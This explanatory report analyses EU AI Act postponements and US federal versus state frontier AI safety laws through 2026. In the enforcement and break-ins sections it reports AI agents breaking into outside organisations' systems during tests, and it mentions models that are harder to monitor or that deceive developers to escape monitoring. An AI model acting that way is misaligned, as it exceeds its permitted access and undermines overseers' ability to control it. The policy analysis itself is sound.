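ChatGPT shifted the argument to general-purpose models, then often called foundation models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on these models, whatever customers used them for. European companies protested in *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* (2023) that the draft "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". That November, France, Germany and Italy also opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

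Von der Leyen defended binding rules on 2 November 2023 at the British government's AI safety summit (*Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit*, 2023). "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason," she said, noting that some people expected them within five years and others did not. She still wanted governments to "act fast", and she drew her reasons from older technologies. She argued that the history of atomic energy showed that scientists had to be independent and free to point out risks, and that aviation had become safe because investigators published every error. Since nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively, she said, developers had to respond quickly when something went wrong, and public authorities needed the power to step in. She proposed that a new European AI Office oversee the most advanced models.

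Von der Leyen's warning did not include a date. She argued for acting quickly because of the uncertainty, so her argument did not depend on any forecast coming true. But legislators could not use it to work out how soon the rules had to be in force.

The negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, including the rules for general-purpose models, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans were to apply after six months, the rules for general-purpose models after one year, those for most high-risk systems after two, and those for AI inside regulated products after three. The rules for general-purpose models were added to the bill last, but they were due to apply a year before the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. The high-risk rules needed more preparation because they relied on detailed technical standards and national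 authorities that did not yet exist.

### The forecast that von der Leyen borrowed

In February 2025 von der Leyen promised at the AI summit in Paris that the EU would raise €200 billion to invest in AI. *Europe must stop chasing US technology hype cycles* (2025), an opinion article, called this a "strange spectacle", coming so soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how cheaply a rival could build a strong model. The same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law to help people sue over harm caused by AI, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

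In April the Commission published its AI Continent plan to put the EU back in the global AI race. A few hours after presenting it, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, was questioned by members of parliament about why the Commission had dropped the liability law (Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*). The plan also included expectations about future AI capability. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes its statement that the next frontier models should "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence".

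In her budget speech of 20 May, von der Leyen said that the Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning "already next year". The speech was about spending rather than regulation. She complained that officials had allocated 90 per cent of the current budget at the start, and listed AI alongside storms, floods and heatwaves as a reason to keep more in reserve. She added that nobody could yet say how far technology would have advanced by the end of the next budget.

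The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used the EU's freedom of information rules to ask what evidence supported the forecast. The Commission took about three months to answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its departments' professional knowledge and scientific literature, and named four people. Three were the company heads Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and one of the most cited AI researchers.

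On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025)). They called the executives' claims "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science" (Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025)). They also argued that repeating such claims would make it harder for the Commission's staff to judge what AI companies told them, just as the staff were starting to regulate those companies. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures.

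The Commission did not withdraw the statement, but its spokesperson denied that it was predicting human-level AI the following year. "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," the spokesperson said, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios, and that the EU should not tie itself to forecasts made five or ten years earlier.

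The reply made a weaker claim than von der Leyen's speech, in which she had said "we expect this to happen", but it fits the rest of her argument. A budget that can adapt to surprises is useful whether human-level reasoning arrives in 2026 or 2050, so she did not need to give a date. The date made the speech more striking and gave her critics something to attack.

The scientists were right to criticize the Commission's method. The Commission had repeated the opinions of a few people, most of whom stood to gain from high expectations, and had published no reasoning that anyone could check. At Bletchley, von der Leyen had called the independence of scientists essential. The scientists' own case was incomplete, because their letter named the three executives and left out Bengio, who had no AI product to sell and had spent years warning about the technology. The executives' financial interest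 was a reason to check their forecast but did not show that it was wrong, a question that a later section examines.

The ICCL then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, that the Commission's answer contained at least one link generated with ChatGPT, as RTÉ also reported.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, nine days after the letter, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. The proposal was part of a "digital omnibus", a package amending several laws at once, which had been in preparation for months. By July 2025 businesses and some governments were asking the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act. Dozens of civil society groups had by then urged the Commission to refuse and to concentrate on carrying out the law, in the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by the digital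 rights network EDRi.

The Commission's stated reason for the delay was that the standards were late. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, for example, but gives no figure or test. European standards bodies were supposed to supply such details through a joint committee, JTC 21, and a company that followed the finished standards could presume that it had met the law. Without them, a firm selling exam-marking software would have to guess what would satisfy an inspector. A complaint to the European Ombudsman also questioned the committee's transparency and mix of experts.

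The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The Parliament and the member states' governments rejected that condition. In a compromise reached in May 2026, they made the latest dates fixed, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. Companies thus got the longest delay the Commission had proposed and knew when it would end.

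The postponement had to take effect before 2 August, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun without the standards. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators missed an expected agreement in late April because they disagreed about which regulated products the Act should cover. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the governments on 29 June. It became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

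| Rules | Original application date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
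| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

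The new ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic naked one. A company breaks the law if it sells a system for this purpose, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its system and it has not taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions. The ban responded to existing use rather than anticipating it. In the recitals, the passages that explain an EU law's purpose, legislators justified the ban by the "widespread use" of such systems since the Act's adoption.

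Other changes were permanent. Most of the Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028. Employers previously had to "ensure" that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The legislators also rejected some of the Commission's proposals, according to the law firm Cooley. The Commission wanted to let companies skip the public register if they judged their own systems not to be high-risk, but these companies must still register, using a shorter form.

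### Missing standards or the AI race?

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* attribute the postponement to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. There is good evidence for this explanation. The standards were missing, and thousands of firms would have had to guess how to comply by the original deadline of August 2026. Experts had also expected the problem. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in two rounds in mid-2024, as the EU was completing the Act. They broadly agreed that the law's ability to keep up with technology would depend more on how authorities applied and enforced it than on its scope or technical detail. Few of them came from industry, which might have put more weight on the cost.

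The choice of which rules to postpone also seems to support the official reason. Talk of an AI race is mostly about frontier models, and the EU left its rules for those models unchanged. A legislature afraid of falling behind would presumably have relaxed those rules first.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI but not those for general-purpose models, which is also what it would have done if it mainly wanted to spare European companies. Most developers of frontier models are American or Chinese, so the general-purpose rules fall largely on foreign companies. The high-risk rules fall on European banks, hospitals, software firms and makers of machines and medical devices.

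The amendment's text is better evidence of the EU's reasons than the list of dates. Missing standards cannot explain why the EU permanently moved machinery out of most of the Act, or why it weakened the duty to train staff. The original Act also allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies were slow. The recitals list these specifications among the things that were late, so the Commission caused part of the delay that justified the postponement. The EU also managed without a technical standard when it wanted to act quickly. It gave companies about four months to work out what "reasonable and adequate" precautions against nudification meant, although the phrase is about as vague as the Act's demand for suitable accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the high-risk duties cover many more systems and require much more paperwork, but it suggests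 that legislators tolerate vagueness more easily when the victims are already known.

Critics on both sides thought competitiveness mattered. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment was described in terms of simplification, burden reduction and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". Groups that defend the Act objected in an *Open Letter* published by Amnesty International that the Commission had gone far beyond the "technical changes" it claimed to be making and had not followed proper procedure. Ojanen and colleagues describe the omnibus as a response to growing geopolitical competition.

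However, concern about competitiveness is not the same as fear of losing a race to AGI. A firm may complain about the cost of documents and inspections without holding any particular view of what AI will do by 2030. European companies made that complaint in 2023, and firms in many industries make it about most laws. In *European AI FOMO*, Bieker and Nolan argue that the fear of missing out on AI's "much-hyped potential" was one of the main forces behind the Commission's new approach. Their argument fits the AI Continent plan and the €200 billion promise quite well, but the amendment itself provides little evidence for it. Its recitals mention innovation and competitiveness but contain no forecast of what AI will be able to do.

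If officials had taken the budget speech literally, they might have seen more reason to keep the Act on schedule. AI that reasoned almost as well as a person in 2026 would presumably spread quickly into hiring, teaching and lending, making the rules for those uses more urgent. Six months after the speech, the Commission proposed to delay them. The missing standards probably determined when the EU had to decide, since the August 2026 deadline was approaching, and worries about competitiveness probably made legislators more willing to grant a long delay and relax other duties. The forecast probably contributed to a general mood at most.

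### Enforcement begins

The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The amendment also gave the AI Office the job of supervising many products built on those models, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its underlying model. The office can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and, if a violation continues, impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)).

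The Commission soon had incidents to investigate, because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' computers that summer during the companies' own tests. Later in August the Commission first used its new powers to demand information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the developers to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

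In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, based on a Euronews report). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The doubt is reasonable, because the Act mainly binds developers that put a model on the EU market, and the agents broke out during testing. In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had had effects, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

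These questions are about what AI systems have already done. The AI Office has also begun briefing the Act's advisory bodies on new capabilities, incidents and how far AI is automating AI research. Officials therefore have a better source of information than in May 2025, though much of that information still comes from the companies.

Pressure to loosen the Act has continued despite the amendment. Raposo argues that the amendment only bought time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. In June 2026 von der Leyen appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who holds a senior role at Siemens, as special envoy for industrial AI. Some members of parliament objected that Siemens had tried to weaken the Act while the EU was drafting it. Regnier replied that the Commission was "fully behind the AI Act" and that Snabe was there for "the other side", meaning innovation (Newswav's *Von der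 Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). Also in June, Anthropic halted access to two of its most capable models. Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission saw this as further proof that Europe needed technological sovereignty, and thought existing EU laws on AI and cybersecurity could help it manage the situation.

Others want the Commission to go much further. In November three research and campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the British computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to the EU's heads of government. They argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities, and that the Commission should follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, including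 how much computation they used. A company that understates that figure may escape those duties until someone finds out, so the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check.

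## Why have US states passed AI safety laws while Washington has not?

No US federal law requires companies that build frontier models to publish safety plans or report accidents. California has required both since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. State and federal politicians heard the same warnings, often from the same people. Federal politicians mostly responded with voluntary promises and executive orders, which a new president can revoke immediately. California's governor vetoed the first safety bill he received but signed a milder one a year later.

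### An order that lasted fifteen months

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Congress did not create one. On 21 July President Biden instead announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They promised to let outsiders test their models before release, guard the models against theft and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. By warning of the danger, the companies had made it seem real and had also made themselves look like the only people who knew how to control it.

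Biden went further on 30 October with Executive Order 14110. Using a defence law from 1950, he required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. The rule was aimed at dangers that no model had yet caused, such as help with making biological weapons or escape from human control. Most of the order's other sections dealt with present concerns, including discrimination, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, and that he had also seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices.

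Congress was slower. In late 2023 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed forums on AI with company heads, researchers and campaigners. They led to a roadmap in May 2024 that called for spending $32 billion a year on AI and left Senate committees to write safety rules.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he issued his own, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He had shifted the focus from AI's dangers to its expected benefits, and the fear of falling behind a rival made those benefits a reason not to regulate. But these expectations probably mattered less than party politics. Republicans had already promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, partly because they said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI developers.

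### A ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China.

Some opponents of the ban replied that AI's future capabilities were very uncertain. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the budget without noticing the ban, said that people had "no idea what AI will be capable of in the next 10 years". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in the *New York Times* that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that after ten years "all bets are off". If nobody can say what AI will do by 2035, a promise not to regulate it until then is reckless, even without proof that a disaster is coming.

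Other opponents were defending existing laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she also worried about children's safety online. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their powers. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina dissenting.

Leicht argued in *A Moving Target*, an essay published straight after the vote, that the fight had been much closer than the margin suggested, partly because opponents of the ban could not say what laws they wanted the states to pass. Leicht opposed the ban because states might need to act urgently at any time, but also thought that nobody yet knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively. On this view, lawmakers should start with measures that make sense however the technology develops, such as reporting requirements, published safety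 plans and whistleblower protection. California soon adopted much the same measures.

### "Doomer narratives were wrong"

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, the investor advising Trump on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier, and many people had found it a smaller advance than they expected. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* sets out his reasons. He argued that five American companies were competing closely, so no single model had pulled ahead and taken all the power. He also said that open-source models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost, and that AI systems still could not set their own goals and needed heavy prompting and checking.

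Sacks dismissed the warning because one version of it, in which the leading AI improves itself and leaves everyone else behind, had not happened. He admitted that the situation could change, and a later section examines how well his claim has held up. Even if he was right in August 2025, that didn't settle whether to regulate, because five competing companies can each release a model that helps criminals break into a hospital.

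That autumn Republican leaders tried and failed to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an order against such laws. The order described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list. It also called for a draft bill to give Congress another chance to preempt state AI laws. *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a briefing by the law firm Lathrop GPM, treats the order as the basis for the administration's later policy.

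A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the December order left the duties in California's law in force. Its main effect on timing was to give legislatures that expected a lawsuit a reason to wait. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed her state's AI safety bill within ten days of the order.

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software weaknesses that the company gave it only to selected organisations, for use in securing their own systems. Epoch AI (2026) found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit weaknesses was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Most earlier warnings had been about future models, but Anthropic's was about an existing model that officials could have tested,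 and the company was giving up sales to act on it.

The release partly inspired a draft executive order on AI safety, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). Trump nearly signed it in late May. The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to the signing, then abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

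One of the few differences between the May draft and the signed order was how long the government could examine a new frontier model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed version allowed up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Companies can also decline to take part. The order disclaims any power to require licences, permits or approval before release (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the reason in its opening, that America leads the world partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

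The warning therefore changed federal policy. The administration had started by abolishing reports to the government, but now it was asking for early access to models. Competition with China limited the change.

### The break-ins and the "hoax"

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had also entered outside systems during tests.

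Amodei cited the attack in an essay on 12 September that called for slower development. He feared that within a year, and perhaps within six months, a similar group of agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This closing-window warning has an unusually near date, and anyone can check it by September 2027. Altman agreed that companies should slow down. He directly rejected the race argument, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination.

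Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world "is a HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, took a call from Trump on stage that day and agreed that people were too alarmed.

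*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), a news analysis, traced the idea of a manufactured panic to Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. Sacks had spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were timed for the midterm elections. Basu thinks the race story suited Trump because it involved a contest America was winning and huge new buildings he could take credit for.

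Trump also asked, as a reason for suspicion, when the leaders of any industry had called for rules that would bankrupt them. But a warning that could cost the speakers money is normally more credible than one that could make them money. A better objection would have been that large companies can afford to obey strict rules while small competitors and open-source developers cannot. Sacks and his co-hosts came close to this objection when they linked the alarm to open-source AI's growing threat to the big companies.

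Despite his dismissal, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". It had used some of that power earlier in the year, when his administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models and the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk. But without a safety law, officials decided case by case which companies to restrain and why.

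House Speaker Mike Johnson made the race argument most plainly on 15 September. He said companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wished, but "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because America would lose its edge to China. That is a reason to oppose a halt in AI development, but a much weaker reason to oppose a bill that would only make companies publish their safety plans. Most of the leading proposals in Congress were closer to that kind of bill.

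### The White House Accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after the hoax posts, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the name the administration had just adopted for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. They agreed to set up four layers of control, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

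1. Internal controls on each model's capabilities and behaviour, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and making sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again.
4. A committee of independent board members to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

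The accord was less of a reversal for Trump than it looks. He had just called the danger of a machine takeover a hoax, but the precautions he agreed to are mostly against hacking, which had already happened. The accord also relies on self-policing, which his allies had proposed during the row. Johnson had said on 15 September that companies "can self-police", and that he and Trump were summoning them to the White House. At the signing, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

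The summer's incidents therefore probably explain the accord's timing, and the race narrative helps explain why nobody can enforce it. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with both views, because it allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the companies. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It should have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline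 for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the auditing deadline before an auditor has checked any of its models.

### What Congress has passed

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no binding law on the safety of frontier models, but it had passed one on a harm that AI already causes. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The House passed it 409 to 2. The victims were already known, as they were when the EU banned nudification systems.

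Congress is not short of safety bills. Members had introduced dozens on AI by mid-September, as Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported, and McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found them more willing to regulate than before but unlikely to do it quickly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that none of the bills had enough support to pass. The main proposals were these:

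- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make large developers publish safety frameworks, and would block state laws on AI development for three years.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks that include loss of control.
- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.
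- John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it.

All four proposals have sponsors from both parties, so partisanship alone does not explain why they stalled. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican senator, cited other priorities and the lack of time before the elections. Several senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their party's weekly lunch on 15 September, the day after Trump's posts. Tillis, who cast the only vote to keep the ban on state laws, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to write the first rules.

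### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt was much more ambitious than the White House Accord. SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as an attack with biological weapons that killed many people or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. From 2026 it would also have needed an independent audit every year. The attorney general could have sued developers for violations, with fines for a first violation of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used to train the model.

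The bill was purely anticipatory, because no AI model had caused a critical harm. Supporters such as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought it would be a mistake to wait for one. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They mainly argued that it would drive developers out of the state and make it risky to publish open models, since the original developer might be held responsible for what others did with them. Wiener weakened the bill during the summer. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

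Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he gave several reasons:

- A rule based on a model's size and cost could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous.
- The bill took no account of where people used a model, and applied the same standards to basic functions as to high-risk decisions.
- A safety framework should be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

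Newsom wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that nobody had yet shown with evidence where AI was heading, and that a law written too early might target the wrong systems. His concern that the law would become outdated had some force. Leicht later judged that within a year, SB 1047's thresholds would have been poor at identifying the most capable models, because developers had found ways to improve a model after its initial training.

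Newsom's reasons for the veto don't fit together perfectly, because the possibility that small models are equally dangerous would make the bill too narrow, while thin evidence would make it too broad. He opened his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He was not against regulating AI in general, since he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, many of them on present problems such as deepfakes. Doubts about the evidence and fear of harming the industry probably both contributed to the veto, but his message does not show which mattered more.

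### The experts' answer

Newsom asked a group of academics to supply the missing analysis. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, was more favourable to early action than the bill's opponents might have expected.

On timing, the group argued that good evidence includes predictions from tests, models and the history of other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. Tobacco companies knew about the dangers of their products long before the public did, and the group said that rules forcing them to disclose what they knew could have saved lives. It reported that evidence that AI could help novices make weapons, or escape control, had grown even in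 the three months since its draft. It also warned that the chance to set up effective rules might not last indefinitely. The group was uncertain whether the people who feared the most extreme risks were right, but said that if they were, the consequences of doing nothing would be extremely serious.

The group did not endorse a particular bill, but it favoured openness through published safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside checks. A government unsure of a forecast can use such rules to find out whether it is coming true.

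### Three narrower laws

Newsom signed SB 53, again sponsored by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Anyone who releases a new frontier model must publish a report on it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

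SB 53 left out the parts of SB 1047 that AI companies had resisted most, namely the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. A company can comply by describing its own precautions honestly, even if they are poor.

The law's definition of an incident also shows how hard it is to anticipate a new kind of harm. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Neither part clearly covers agents that break into another company's computers without hurting anyone, especially during a test, and the first serious incidents under the law were of this kind.

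New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed it in December after getting the legislature to agree to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

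Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The companies in the White House Accord promised to hire auditors a year earlier, but they can drop that promise without penalty, whereas a company that skips the Illinois audit will break the law.

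State legislators passed all three laws because of harm they expected, not in response to the summer's break-ins. California and New York had acted the year before, and the Illinois legislature normally finishes its session in May, which was before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Washington made its largest move after harm had occurred.

### Why the states and Washington differ

Competition with China explains less of Washington's inaction than federal leaders suggest, though it is the reason they give most often. SB 53 binds the same companies that a federal law would, so if publishing a safety framework helped China, California's law would already be helping it. Trump did make that complaint in his December order. But governors are not responsible for national security and can leave the rivalry to Washington. State politicians have a similar fear, that companies will move away, and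 it probably helped to defeat SB 1047. That fear had less force against SB 53, which required little that the companies were not already doing.

Industry lobbying explains what the laws contain better than it explains whether they exist. In California and New York, companies and their investors got the strictest duties removed and then let a weaker bill through, or in Anthropic's case supported it. In Washington they had more to gain, because a federal law could replace every state law at once. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It campaigns for a single national standard, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

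Preemption also makes a federal compromise harder to reach. Republican leaders want a national law largely because it would override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee responsible for AI, opposes overriding them if the federal standard is weak. The Obernolte–Trahan draft offered a compromise that would block state laws for only three years, but a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a disagreement like this can stop one from passing. State legislators don't face the same trade-off, because they can vote for a safety law without giving up anyone else's law in exchange.

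The party in power matters too. Democrats controlled the governor's office and both chambers in all three states, and no Republican state has passed a comparable law on frontier models. The nearest test was in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored a transparency bill much like California's in early 2026. The White House told the state's lawmakers that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill stalled. Republican legislators could evidently take the warnings seriously, but they had to defy their own president to act on them.

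The later bills probably passed mainly because they were narrower. To vote for SB 1047, a legislator had to believe that AI might soon cause a catastrophe and that the state could recognise an unreasonable risk of one. Voting for SB 53 required believing much less. Someone who expected a catastrophe could support it as an early warning system, and someone who thought the idea was science fiction could support it because it cost the companies little. The weak forecasts were therefore a good reason to veto SB 1047 but only a weak reason to reject SB 53.

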